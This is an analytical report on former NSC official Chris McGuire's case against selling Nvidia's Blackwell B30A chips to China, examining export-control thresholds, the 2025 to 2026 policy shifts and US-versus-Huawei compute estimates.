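# Chris McGuire's case against selling Nvidia Blackwell chips to China

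## The B30A chip and the decision McGuire opposed

Chris McGuire, a former White House and State Department official, opposes selling China any version of Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation of AI chips on sale in late 2025. Nvidia, an American company, supplies most of the world's high-end AI chips. In October 2025, President Donald Trump was considering whether to let it export a reduced Blackwell chip, which the press called the B30A. In Reuters' *Nvidia Blackwell Chip Sales to China Would End US AI Lead* (2025), McGuire said on 29 October that if the B30A went to China, "there are effectively no AI chip export controls anymore". He argued that the US was ahead in AI because it was ahead in chips and computing power, and that giving away this advantage would lead at best to something "like a tie" and at worst to the US falling behind. He added that Washington "would be trading China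 our most advanced technology for soybean purchases". Soybeans were one of the American exports at stake in trade talks at the time.

McGuire's claim about export controls referred only to the controls on chips. Restrictions on the machines that make chips would have stayed in force, as would the ban on the B300, the full-strength Blackwell flagship. He argued that banning the B300 achieves little if the buyer can link up twice as many B30As. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, made the same point in the same story. The prediction of a tie at best is more pessimistic than the IFP figures that Reuters printed beside it, in which the US would still have four times China's computing power if sales were modest.

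McGuire helped write the policy he is defending. From 2022 to 2024 he was deputy senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and defense policy. His Council on Foreign Relations biography, *Chris McGuire*, says he "crafted and implemented" the Biden administration's technology protection strategy, including all of its semiconductor export controls. He worked at the State Department until the summer of 2025 and later joined the Council, a New York think tank, as a senior fellow. Earlier in a government career of more than a decade, he worked on nuclear arms control with Russia and directed research for the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. His role in the policy is a reason to trust his account of what the controls were for, but also to check his claims about their effectiveness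 against other people's numbers.

### What the chip does

An AI chip multiplies and adds large grids of numbers, doing many of these operations at once. Developers need it for two jobs, one of which is training. They feed a model huge amounts of text or other data and gradually adjust its billions of internal values, called parameters, until its predictions improve. Training can take months on thousands of linked chips, and the main limit is how fast the chips calculate.

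Running a finished model strains the hardware differently. For every word or fragment of a word in the answer, the chip has to read the model's parameters out of memory. Suppose the parameters fill 100 gigabytes and the memory delivers 4 terabytes a second. The chip can then read them through 40 times a second, so a single user gets about 40 fragments a second at most, however quick the processor. (Serving many users together spreads each reading across all of them, and then calculating speed matters again.)

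The export rules measure a chip's calculating speed by total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it is working on. Nvidia's 2020 flagship, the A100, performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. TPP does not include memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves to and from memory.

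| | B300 | B30A (as reported) | H200 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | Blackwell | Blackwell | Hopper | Hopper |
| TPP | about 60,000 | about 30,000 | about 15,800 | about 2,400 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 8 | 4 | 4.8 | 4 |
| Reported price per chip in 2025 | $53,000 | $22,500 | $40,000–55,000 | $10,000–13,000 |

The Blackwell figures and all the prices come from the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), which drew on press reports. Hopper is the generation before Blackwell. Its best chip, the H200, has the same processor as the older H100 but faster memory. The H20 is a Hopper chip that Nvidia cut down for China.

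A B300 joins two processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) to eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. The B30A would have been half a B300, with one die and four stacks. At the reported prices, two B30As would cost $45,000, compared with $53,000 for one B300. But a data center built from the smaller chips needs more networking and server parts, which cost more than the chips save. The Institute for Progress estimates that a training cluster of B30As would cost about 20 percent more than an equally powerful cluster of B300s, and thinks Chinese state subsidies could easily cover the difference.

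The B30A has more than 12 times the TPP of the H20 and the same memory bandwidth, so it would help a Chinese lab enormously in training a large model but hardly at all in generating text for one user at a time. The H20 already beats the banned H100 at running models, as the Institute acknowledges in a footnote. McGuire's concern about the B30A is therefore strongest for training and for serving models to very large numbers of people.

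These specifications come only from reports, and the Institute warned that the real chip might differ in name, design or performance. Adamson, Khan and colleagues at the Institute also cited a report of a China-only "B30" with 80 percent of the performance of a standard Blackwell. The uncertainty barely weakens McGuire's argument, because the other versions under discussion were stronger than the B30A. A B300 with its performance cut by 30 percent, for example, would score about 42,000.

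### The controls and their thresholds

In October 2022 the US barred exports to China of AI chips at least as capable as the A100. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* describes the goal as maximizing the American advantage by making it hard for China to develop or run AI models at scale. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, had explained the reasoning in a speech the month before. The US had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of competitors, but Sullivan said it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. Under his approach, any sale that adds much to China's computing power is a loss, even if the chip is a year old and the previous approach would have treated the sale as harmless.

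The first version of the rule covered only chips that combined high performance with fast links to other chips, so Nvidia slowed the links and kept selling. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, replaced the test for links with two others. A chip now needs a license for China if its TPP is 4,800 or more, or if its TPP is 1,600 or more and its performance density, meaning TPP divided by the area of the die in square millimeters, is at least 5.92. The second test stops companies from selling many small, efficient chips that together match a large one.

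The H20 passed the tests because it scores about 2,400 on a die of roughly 800 square millimeters, for a density of about 3. Nvidia designed it to pass, according to Brookings. The B30A could not have come close to passing. It scores 30,000 on a single die, and chipmaking machines cannot print a die much larger than 850 square millimeters, so its density is at least 35.

The figure of 18 times the limit comes from dividing 30,000 by 1,600, which gives 18.75. The 1,600 threshold is the one that applies to so dense a chip, but it is the lower of the two. The higher is 4,800, which the sponsors of a 2025 Senate amendment used in the Congressional Record (2025) to identify "the most powerful" AI chips, and the B30A scores about six times that. The chip is therefore far above both thresholds. Domino Theory, an online magazine, quoted Konstantin Pilz of the RAND research institute calling B30A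 exports "a drastic and unprecedented weakening of export controls".

### From the August remark to the H200

Trump raised the idea of selling China a weaker Blackwell chip on 11 August 2025. He said no other country would have the top Blackwell for five years, but he might make a deal on a lesser version and "take 30% to 50% off of it". Earlier that year, his administration had required licenses for H20 sales to China, then announced that it would grant them. China's regulators responded by telling Chinese companies not to buy the H20, either to help domestic chipmakers or, as the Institute for Progress suspected, to hold out for a better chip.

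On 29 October, the day McGuire spoke to Reuters, Trump said he might discuss the "super-duper" Blackwell with the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, at their meeting in South Korea the next day. After the meeting, Trump told reporters that they had discussed chips in general but not approving Blackwell sales, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Says Nvidia Chip Talks With Xi Didn't Cover Blackwell* (2025). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had no plans to sell Blackwell in China at that point, but he told reporters, "I hope so someday" (Fortune, 2025).

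The refusal came in stages over the following week. In an interview broadcast on 2 November, Trump said he would let nobody outside the US have the most advanced chips, which Reuters' *Blackwell Chips Won't Be Exported* (2025) called an apparent reversal. His statement left some doubt about a cut-down version. Two days later his press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said the administration did not want to sell Blackwell to China "at this time". *Nvidia's Blackwell Not For Sale to China 'At This Time'* (Clifford, 2025), which reported her remark, also noted that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had suggested China might get the chip once it was outdated. On 6 November the news site The Information reported that the White House had told other agencies it would not permit sales of the B30A. Reuters' *US to block Nvidia's sale of scaled-down AI chips to China* (2025), which relayed that report,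 said Nvidia had already given samples to several Chinese customers.

The outcome McGuire wanted lasted about a month. On 8 December the administration announced that it would approve exports of the H200. At a Council on Foreign Relations briefing the next day, he called this "a sea change" in American policy toward China. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, saw it as an attempted compromise between people who wanted to protect Nvidia's global market share and people who feared that the US would lose its advantage in AI.

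Allowing H200 sales was a compromise on the terms Sullivan had rejected, under which China could buy the previous generation of chips but not the current one. The H200 has about half the TPP of a B30A, but more than six times that of the H20 and more than three times the 4,800 threshold. Refusing to sell the B30A therefore did not preserve the 2022 and 2023 thresholds as a working limit on sales to China. In January 2026, BIS published a rule setting conditions for H200 licenses. McGuire did not think those conditions would keep the chips from China's military or stop its AI industry from closing the gap. According to Lawfare, he concluded that the only sensible policy was to export no AI chips to China. This went well beyond what he had said in October, when the question was whether to sell a single chip.

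### The law in December 2026

Nvidia still cannot sell Blackwell chips to China, because the chips need a license and the administration does not intend to grant one. This is executive policy, so a president could reverse it without Congress, and the events of late 2025 showed how quickly a position on chips can change. The administration has meanwhile tightened the rules around the ban. McGuire (2026) explains in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that new rules of 16 November 2026 require a license for AI chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The rules also bar China from renting access to large quantities of the chips it may not buy.

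The AI Overwatch Act would write the ban on Blackwell sales into law. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced it in the Senate as *S. 4456* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on 30 April 2026. In early May, the sponsors said in a summary published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) that the bill would keep the most capable chips from adversaries "under any circumstances". In July, Banks got the measure into the Senate's version of the annual defense authorization bill, but according to his own summary, the ban would last 18 months (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026).

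The Act would allow exports of weaker chips such as the H200 under certain conditions. The Commerce Department would have to license each export, after certifying to Congress that the export would not reduce American supply or give unauthorized parties remote access. Congress would have 30 days to block a license, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). This falls well short of the total prohibition McGuire wants, but it would settle the question he raised in October 2025.

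As of 5 December 2026, the Act is not law. In November, Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reported that lawmakers and advocates said passage had become more likely after news of Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico, reported that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December. Faisal writes that Scott's approval was the last one needed, since House and Senate leaders had already agreed to attach the Act and two related bills to the defense package. Congress has passed that package every year for more than half a century.

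Passage is likely, as McGuire says, but an earlier Banks proposal, the GAIN AI Act, was dropped from the final defense bill after the Senate passed it in 2025. The act would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones, and Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support.

McGuire wrote on 5 December that the new Act would restrict Blackwell sales for "at least 18 months" and so prevent "future backsliding". If the 18 months start at enactment at the end of 2026, they end around the middle of 2028, more than four years after Nvidia first announced Blackwell. By then, officials could again consider Bessent's suggestion that China might have the chip once it was outdated.

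## How McGuire measures the American lead in computing power

McGuire bases his argument on the claim that computing power is the one part of AI in which the US is clearly ahead. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which the Council on Foreign Relations published in December 2025, he lists five other ingredients of AI (data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity generation) and judges China equal or better in every one, but gives no figures for that ranking. By his own data, the US also has a large advantage in money, with US cloud companies spending seven times as much on AI data centers as their Chinese competitors. He attributes this gap mainly to chips, since a company that cannot get them has little reason to build data centers.

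McGuire expects the American lead to matter more each year. The computing power needed to train a leading model has grown about fourfold a year since 2018, and he thinks Chinese chip production cannot keep up.

### Performance per chip times number of chips

McGuire explained his measure in *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, an autumn 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology. He multiplies the number of chips by the performance of each, measured as total processing performance (TPP). By this measure, a country can make up for weak chips by producing more of them, which is the stated strategy of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips.

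McGuire assumes that ten weak chips can do the work of one that is ten times stronger. They may do less, because chips that train a model together have to keep exchanging results, and they sit idle while they wait. He said he had made the same assumption in government, partly because the losses from this waiting are hard to model and partly because he thought Chinese engineers could overcome them. Any real losses would make the American lead larger than he calculates.

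Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, says Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD links 8,192 chips in one system. Chips that are far apart in it must share connections, which can become congested. Nvidia's standard rack holds only 72 chips, but all of them can communicate at full speed at once.

McGuire responds to people impressed by Huawei's giant SuperPoD systems mainly by arguing that Huawei cannot build many of them. He calculates that even on generous assumptions, Huawei could make about 600 SuperPoDs by 2027, while Nvidia would make almost 300,000 racks. This overstates the difference, because a SuperPoD contains more than 100 times as many chips as a rack. Comparing his totals for computing power is fairer.

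### What the two roadmaps imply

In 2025, Nvidia and Huawei published specifications for the chips they planned to release over the next few years. McGuire compared the specifications and found that the best American chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's best. He forecast that this ratio would rise to 17 by the second half of 2027.

The first figure is easy to check. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) gives the speed of Huawei's best chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, as 752 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 752 × 16 = 12,032. The B300's TPP is about 60,000, five times as much.

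Blablová and Rahman, who also wrote for Epoch AI, put the gap at only three times. They compared the 910C with the B200, a slightly older Blackwell chip, and counted only 16-bit speed. On that basis, even the B300 is 3.3 times as fast as the 910C. The rest of McGuire's fivefold gap comes from the B300's extra speed on 4-bit numbers, which are most useful for running finished models. McGuire wrongly writes that relying on TPP leaves out the benefits of such short formats. The B300's TPP already includes them, since its 16-bit speed alone would give it a TPP of only 40,000. For training in 16-bit numbers, the gap between the best chips in 2025 was closer to three times than to five.

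McGuire had given ChinaTalk different numbers a few months earlier, with the lead at about four times in 2025 and rising to 26 times in 2027. The 2025 figure seems to have changed from four to five because he used a different baseline. In the interview, he treated the 910C as roughly equal to Nvidia's H100 and said the best Nvidia chip was about four times as powerful as the H100. Dividing the best Nvidia chip's score by the 910C's own score, which is lower than the H100's, gives five.

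The drop from 26 to 17 is harder to explain. The 26-fold figure comes from comparing a chip that Nvidia planned for the third quarter of 2027 with the one Huawei planned for the same year. The later report charts the best chip on sale in the first half of each year, which would exclude Nvidia's newest. But McGuire also says in that report that the 17-fold gap applies to the second half of 2027, so the two forecasts are not quite consistent.

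McGuire observed that Huawei's chips would get weaker in 2026. The two versions of the new Ascend 950 have a TPP of about 8,000, a third less than the 910C's. He suggested that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, might have illicitly made most of the 910C's processor dies, and that Huawei was struggling to make equally good ones in China. A teardown cited by Epoch AI found TSMC dies inside the 910C. Epoch adds that Huawei cut the size of each die from about 665 to 400 square millimeters, probably because smaller dies are less likely to contain a defect. Unlike the 910C, the new chip can work directly with 8-bit floating-point numbers, an advantage not reflected in its TPP.

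### Working out the 2025 figure

The number of chips is much less certain than their performance. The US Commerce Department said Huawei would make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while people familiar with the company's plans said 300,000 to 400,000. McGuire used 400,000 for his median case and 800,000 for his aggressive case. For Nvidia, he assumed 4.5 million chips, the middle of a range given by its chief executive. He assumed 80 percent would be Blackwell chips and the rest Hopper.

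In the median case, Huawei produces 400,000 chips at 12,032 TPP each, or about 4.8 billion TPP in total. Nvidia's 900,000 Hopper chips, at about 15,800 each, come to 14 billion. The total for its 3.6 million Blackwell chips depends on the mix, because a B200 scores 36,000 and a B300 about 60,000. If Nvidia made equal numbers of each, they would add 173 billion, bringing its total to 187 billion. Huawei's output would then be 2.6 percent of Nvidia's. The figure would be 3.3 percent if every Blackwell were a B200 and 2.1 percent if every one were a B300.

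These results match McGuire's, which are under 3 percent in the median case and about 5 percent in the aggressive case. He forecast that these shares would fall to 1 and 2 percent by 2027, as Nvidia's chips improved faster than Huawei could expand production.

McGuire's aggressive case of 800,000 chips was close to the estimate of a leading specialist firm, though he described it as double the highest public estimate. Three months earlier, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) at SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, had put Huawei's 2025 output at 805,000 in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. McGuire cites SemiAnalysis for a figure of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025. In that analysis, a similar range (250,000 to 300,000) is the number of chips that Chinese-made memory could support in 2026.

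### Why Huawei makes so few

Export controls stop Chinese companies from having advanced AI chips made at TSMC, so Huawei depends on SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. SMIC cannot buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns and which only the Dutch company ASML makes. In his testimony to Congress, *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire (2025) called these machines the most complex ever put into serial production. He argued that their complexity makes China's success in copying solar panels and batteries a poor guide to chips. A factory using only Chinese equipment, he said, could probably make chips no better than those of 2004.

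Without the machines, SMIC remains at the 7-nanometer generation, which Nvidia last used for the A100 in 2020. The name no longer describes a physical length, but a lower number means more transistors in the same area. Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips.

Blablová and Rahman report that fewer than half of SMIC's 7-nanometer chips work, compared with about 90 percent at TSMC. Production is also slower. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a JP Morgan estimate of eight months from starting a wafer to finishing an Ascend chip, while TSMC takes about three for similar chips.

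Memory was the tightest limit, however. The US announced controls on exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China in December 2024, but gave companies about a month to comply. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in that month, according to Patel and colleagues, who put China's total stockpile at 13 million. They expected the stockpile to run out around the end of 2025, and China's main memory maker, CXMT, to produce only about 2 million stacks in 2026.

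McGuire mentions the memory shortage but emphasizes SMIC more. Patel and colleagues disagreed with him about SMIC, which they thought would soon be able to make enough dies for more than 5 million Ascend 910Cs a year, if there were enough memory to go with them. That many 910Cs would have about a sixth of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026. If Patel and colleagues were right, the American lead in production, as McGuire measures it, depends heavily on the HBM controls.

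### What the measure leaves out

McGuire measures the American lead by comparing Nvidia's computing power with Huawei's. He argues that including other chipmakers would make the lead larger, because Google's own AI chips added about 34 percent to Nvidia's computing power in 2025, while those of the Chinese firm Cambricon would add only 12 percent to Huawei's. But Cambricon is only one of several smaller Chinese chipmakers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which covers all the chips made so far, estimates that nine of them together add about 29 percent to Huawei's total. Their share may be growing, since Cambricon alone was aiming for half a million chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500000 AI chips in 2026*. Including the other chipmakers on both sides may therefore change the measured lead very little.

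He also relies on advertised performance, and here he is right that a correction would probably favor the US. On paper the 910C has 76 percent of the H100's 16-bit speed, but the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found that it delivered about 60 percent. Huawei's software is also less mature. Epoch AI recounts that when DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, the run failed even though Huawei sent engineers to help.

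Nvidia's lead is smaller in memory bandwidth. The B300 has nearly seven times the peak 4-bit speed of the better Ascend 950 but only twice the bandwidth. Epoch assumes that the Ascend costs about half as much, which would make the two chips roughly equal in bandwidth per dollar. Huawei is therefore a more serious competitor in running models for users than in training them.

The biggest limitation is that McGuire counts what each company makes in a year. Chinese AI developers also use chips that they have imported legally or smuggled in, and they rent others in foreign data centers. The Institute for Progress put the US lead in installed AI supercomputers at about fivefold, compared with 20-fold or more in McGuire's production figures.

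ChinaTalk's estimate shows where the difference comes from. It uses H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same peak speed.

| Source of China's computing power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |
| Chips rented remotely | 1,026,000 |
| Total | about 2.8 million |

The leading chip designers had produced about 20 million H100-equivalents in all. If the US could use everything that China could not, its lead would be about six to one. The estimate for China is very uncertain, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. ChinaTalk's separate demand-side estimate was also 2.8 million, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk's figure assumes that China's chips are in use only 20 percent of the time. Without that assumption, its calculation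 gives a minimum of about 558,000 H100-equivalents.

Only about a third of the computing power China can use comes from Chinese chips. McGuire's production figures therefore greatly overstate the current lead of American developers, though they are a good measure of how much computing power China would have if it had to supply itself, and so of how much foreign chips are worth to it. If the US manages to stop smuggling and remote rental, the lead in usable computing power should move closer to the lead in production, because old chips wear out and China would have to replace them with its own.

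### How the forecasts have fared

A year later, Huawei's output looks more like McGuire's aggressive case than his median one. The shares in the last row are of computing power produced during the year. McGuire gave only the aggressive share for 2026. The median share is half of that because his median case assumes half as many chips.

| | McGuire, median case | McGuire, aggressive case | Epoch AI estimate |
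|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips, 2025 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| Huawei chips, 2026 | 1 million | 2 million | 1.5 million |
| Nvidia chips, 2026 | 6.75 million | 6.75 million | 5.9 million |
| Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's, 2026 | about 2% | about 4% | under 4% |

Epoch AI's numbers are also estimates, and they depend partly on SemiAnalysis data. But even at the high end of Epoch's uncertainty range for Huawei, the company's computing power is only 6 percent of Nvidia's. McGuire was too confident about the number of chips, but he was right that Nvidia had an enormous lead in production.

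Huawei exceeded the forecasts by working around the memory shortage. Patel and colleagues had expected it to make fewer than a million chips in 2026 unless it got more foreign HBM. Epoch thinks half of the 1.5 million chips are Ascend 950PRs, which probably use slower, more plentiful memory and have half the bandwidth of the 910C. Another 430,000 are 910Cs, built with stockpiled or smuggled HBM. Only about 240,000 chips contain HBM made in China, just below the range Patel and colleagues had predicted.

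Even that may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 25 November 2026) reported that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume. Huawei was shipping what it called its own HBM but did not name the supplier.

McGuire's forecast for chip quality has held up less well. He expected Huawei's first chip better than Nvidia's H200 to be the Ascend 960, at the end of 2027. In September 2026, Huawei said it would launch the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027, according to Reuters' *China's Huawei Sets 2027 Launch For New AI Chips* (2026). Caijing's *华为轮值董事长汪涛：昇腾960芯片将于2027年Q1发布* (2026) noted that this was three quarters earlier than planned.

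Epoch AI forecasts a 17.5-fold gap in 2027, close to McGuire's 17, but its forecast compares Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, with the Ascend 950. The Ascend 960 should be twice as fast as the 950, so its arrival would cut the gap to about nine-fold. Epoch also reports that the densest racks for Rubin Ultra, Rubin's successor, have been delayed to 2028, which makes the 26-fold gap McGuire once predicted for 2027 very unlikely.

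An earlier launch does not give Huawei more memory or factory capacity, though. The company admitted at the same event that supply could not keep up (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

McGuire predicts that the production lead will keep growing. Whether it does depends mostly on what replaces the stockpile of foreign HBM, which Epoch AI expects to run out in 2026. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output would be about 1 percent of Nvidia's in 2028. If Huawei could also smuggle in ten times that amount of HBM, which Epoch considers implausible, its output would reach about 11 percent. Chinese memory production is growing fast, and in an optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. That is at least 13 times its 2026 output but less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

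## What B30A sales would do to the lead

Selling the B30A would have let Chinese companies buy chips from the same factories that supply American companies, so Huawei's difficulties would have mattered much less. Nvidia's plan to offer only half a B300 would have given little protection, since a buyer could link twice as many chips.

### What it costs to use half-chips

The Institute for Progress estimated the extra cost at about 20 percent by breaking a training cluster's costs into servers, networking and energy. Nobody had published a price for a B30A server, so its researchers worked from Hopper prices. An eight-chip server costs about 10 times as much as a single chip for the H200 and about 13 times as much for the H20, because the rest of the server costs much the same with either chip. These multiples give $530,000 for a B300 server and $293,000 for a B30A server, so two B30A servers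 cost about 1.1 times as much as one B300 server.

Networking costs twice as much, because there are twice as many chips to connect. Energy costs 0.8 times as much, on the assumption that a B300 server draws 2.4 times the power of a B30A server. In a typical B300 cluster, servers make up 71 percent of the cost, networking 19 percent and energy 10 percent, so the B30A cluster costs:

(0.71 × 1.1) + (0.19 × 2) + (0.10 × 0.8) = 1.24 times as much

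Most of the extra 24 percent comes from networking. The energy saving is doubtful because the Institute got the 2.4 figure by comparing the H200 with the H20, whose speed Nvidia had cut by much more than half. If a B30A drew exactly half the power of a B300, the total would be 1.26.

The estimate also compares peak performance. The two dies in a B300 exchange data inside one package, while two B30As must do so over a network, which may leave them idle some of the time. The Institute expected little loss, because the B30A has the same ratio of computing speed to memory bandwidth as the B300, and developers could divide up the work similarly. Even a premium of 30 or 40 percent would not have stopped a well-funded lab, and the real limit on China would have been the number of B30As it could buy.

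### Nine scenarios for 2026

The Institute modeled this by estimating how much computing power each country would acquire in 2026, measured in B300-equivalents. It expected American companies to make 6.89 million, which it calculated by dividing a forecast of 4.34 million for Nvidia by Nvidia's 63 percent share of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity, which almost all American AI chips need. It put China's own output at 167,000 by averaging two forecasts for Huawei and adding 50 percent for other Chinese chipmakers. It assumed that American buyers would get 75 percent of what American companies did not sell to China and other countries would get the rest.

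With no sales and no smuggling, the US acquires 5.17 million (0.75 × 6.89 million) to China's 0.167 million, a lead of 31 to 1.

Now suppose China buys B30As equal to 26 percent of Nvidia's planned output, which was China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls. That is 1.13 million B300-equivalents, or about 2.3 million B30As, and it raises China's total to 1.30 million. The American total depends on whether Nvidia and its suppliers can make extra chips for China:

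- If supply can expand, American buyers still get 5.17 million, and the lead is 5.17 ÷ 1.30 = 4.0.
- If supply is fixed, only 5.76 million chips remain for everyone else. American buyers get 75 percent of them, or 4.32 million, and the lead is 4.32 ÷ 1.30 = 3.3.

The other scenarios work the same way.

| What China gets from American companies | Millions of B300-equivalents | US lead if supply can expand | US lead if supply is fixed |
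|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 31 | 31 |
| Smuggled chips, 4% of planned US output | 0.28 | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 1.13 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 1.95 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 45% of all US companies' planned output | 3.10 | 1.6 | China leads by 1.1 |

The Institute's text gives the share of planned output behind the 1.6 lead as 31 percent instead of 45, but 31 percent would produce a lead of 2.2. The 31 percent figure seems to be China's share of final sales. If the industry makes 45 extra chips for every 100 it had planned, China gets 45 out of 145, or 31 percent.

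The headline comparison, a drop in the lead from 31 to 4, exaggerates the effect of the sales. Smuggling was already happening, so the realistic starting point was about 11. The 31 is also sensitive to the estimate of China's own production, because it is calculated by dividing by that small number. If China made 250,000 B300-equivalents, which is closer to what Epoch AI's later estimate for Huawei implies, the lead without sales or smuggling would drop to 21. With sales of 26 percent, the same change would lower the lead only from 4.0 to 3.7, because imported chips would make up most of China's total. The results for large sales are therefore the most reliable part of the table, provided that China would buy that many chips.

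How many B30As China would buy is uncertain. The Institute calls the 26 percent case conservative, but that share dates from when Nvidia was far smaller. At the Institute's own prices, the 2.3 million B30As in that case would cost about $83 billion, including servers, and the 45 percent case would cost over $140 billion. The Institute based the 45 percent figure on 2024, when Chinese companies stockpiled chipmaking machines and several foreign suppliers earned well over 40 percent of their revenue in China.

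### Four-bit and eight-bit numbers

The 31-to-1 lead also depends on how many bits a chip uses for each number. The B300 performs 5,000 trillion operations a second in the 8-bit format, FP8, and 15,000 trillion in the 4-bit format, FP4. Its TPP is based on the 4-bit speed, so a developer who works in 8 bits gets only two-thirds of that TPP (5,000 × 8 compared with 15,000 × 4).

In December 2025, the Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* replaced the 31 with a range of 21 to 49. The lower figure is two-thirds of 31. For the upper figure, the Institute assumed that 70 percent of American computing power can use 4-bit calculation and runs three times as fast with it, which multiplies the American total by 2.4. It also assumed that Chinese chips could not calculate in 4 bits, but Huawei's Ascend 950 can, so 49 is probably too high.

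Blackwell sales would have removed this advantage too, because the B30A has the same 4-bit hardware as the B300. Applying the Institute's method to sales of 26 percent, with expandable supply, gives a lead of about 3.7 times in 8-bit work and 3.4 times in 4-bit work. The H200, a Hopper chip, cannot calculate in 4 bits. A training cluster of H200s costs about 50 percent more than an equally fast B300 cluster in 8-bit work, but about five times as much if the B300s can use their full 4-bit speed. At the end of 2025, however, the Institute knew of no leading lab using this extra speed to train large models. It estimated that unlimited H200 sales would leave the US between 1.2 and 6.7 times ahead, depending on how much China bought and how far American labs adopted the 4-bit format.

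### Would the best case be a tie?

In the Institute's table, the US stays between 1.7 and 4 times ahead in computing power if only Nvidia sells to China, so McGuire's warning to Reuters that a tie would be the best case does not hold for computing power alone. The table reaches parity only when other companies also sell to China, including Google and Amazon, which mostly rent out their chips. To create a tie alone, Nvidia would have to send China two-thirds of its planned output, or about 5.7 million B30As, if supply is fixed. If supply can expand, it would have to sell China more chips than it had planned to make for the whole world.

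In McGuire's defense, he was talking about AI as a whole, and he thinks China is equal or better in everything except computing power. If he is right, a lead of two or three to one in chips might amount to a rough tie overall. National totals are also a poor measure of the computing power available to a single project. A Chinese company with enough B30As could match the largest American training cluster even if the US had four times as many chips in total, spread over more companies. McGuire accepted in his ChinaTalk interview that China might already be able to support one serious competitor by concentrating its domestic chips in that company.

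His October remark left out the number of chips sold, which decides the outcome. He was more careful after the H200 decision. In *The Future of U.S. Chip Controls in the Global Tech Race*, the transcript of a December 2025 briefing at the Council on Foreign Relations, he said that a single H200 "doesn't actually matter" and that "the whole point here is aggregation". He said small sales would have less strategic effect and very large ones would make a big difference. By the same reasoning, approving the B30A with a tight limit on numbers would have preserved much more of the lead than approving it without one.

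### The H200 projection

The closest McGuire comes to calculating the effect of B30A sales is his estimate for the H200. In his December report for the Council on Foreign Relations, he assumed that Nvidia would export 3 million H200s to China in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. He concluded that China would acquire more computing power in 2026 than it could make itself in any one year until at least 2028 or 2029. To avoid exaggerating the effect, he used his aggressive projection of Huawei's production.

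The arithmetic is correct. Three million H200s have a combined TPP of about 47 billion. In McGuire's aggressive case, Huawei makes 1 million Ascend 910Cs and 1 million Ascend 950s in 2026, with a combined TPP of about 20 billion, and 4 million Ascend 950s in 2027, with a combined TPP of about 32 billion. To match the imports, Huawei would need to make several million units of a better chip.

The same 3 million H200s equal about 790,000 B300-equivalents, 30 percent less than the Institute's smallest B30A sale. In the Institute's model, selling them would leave the US with a lead of 5.4 to 1 if supply can expand. McGuire says the chips would account for only about 9 percent of the computing power Nvidia produces in 2026. Under the Institute's lower forecast for Nvidia, the share would be 18 percent.

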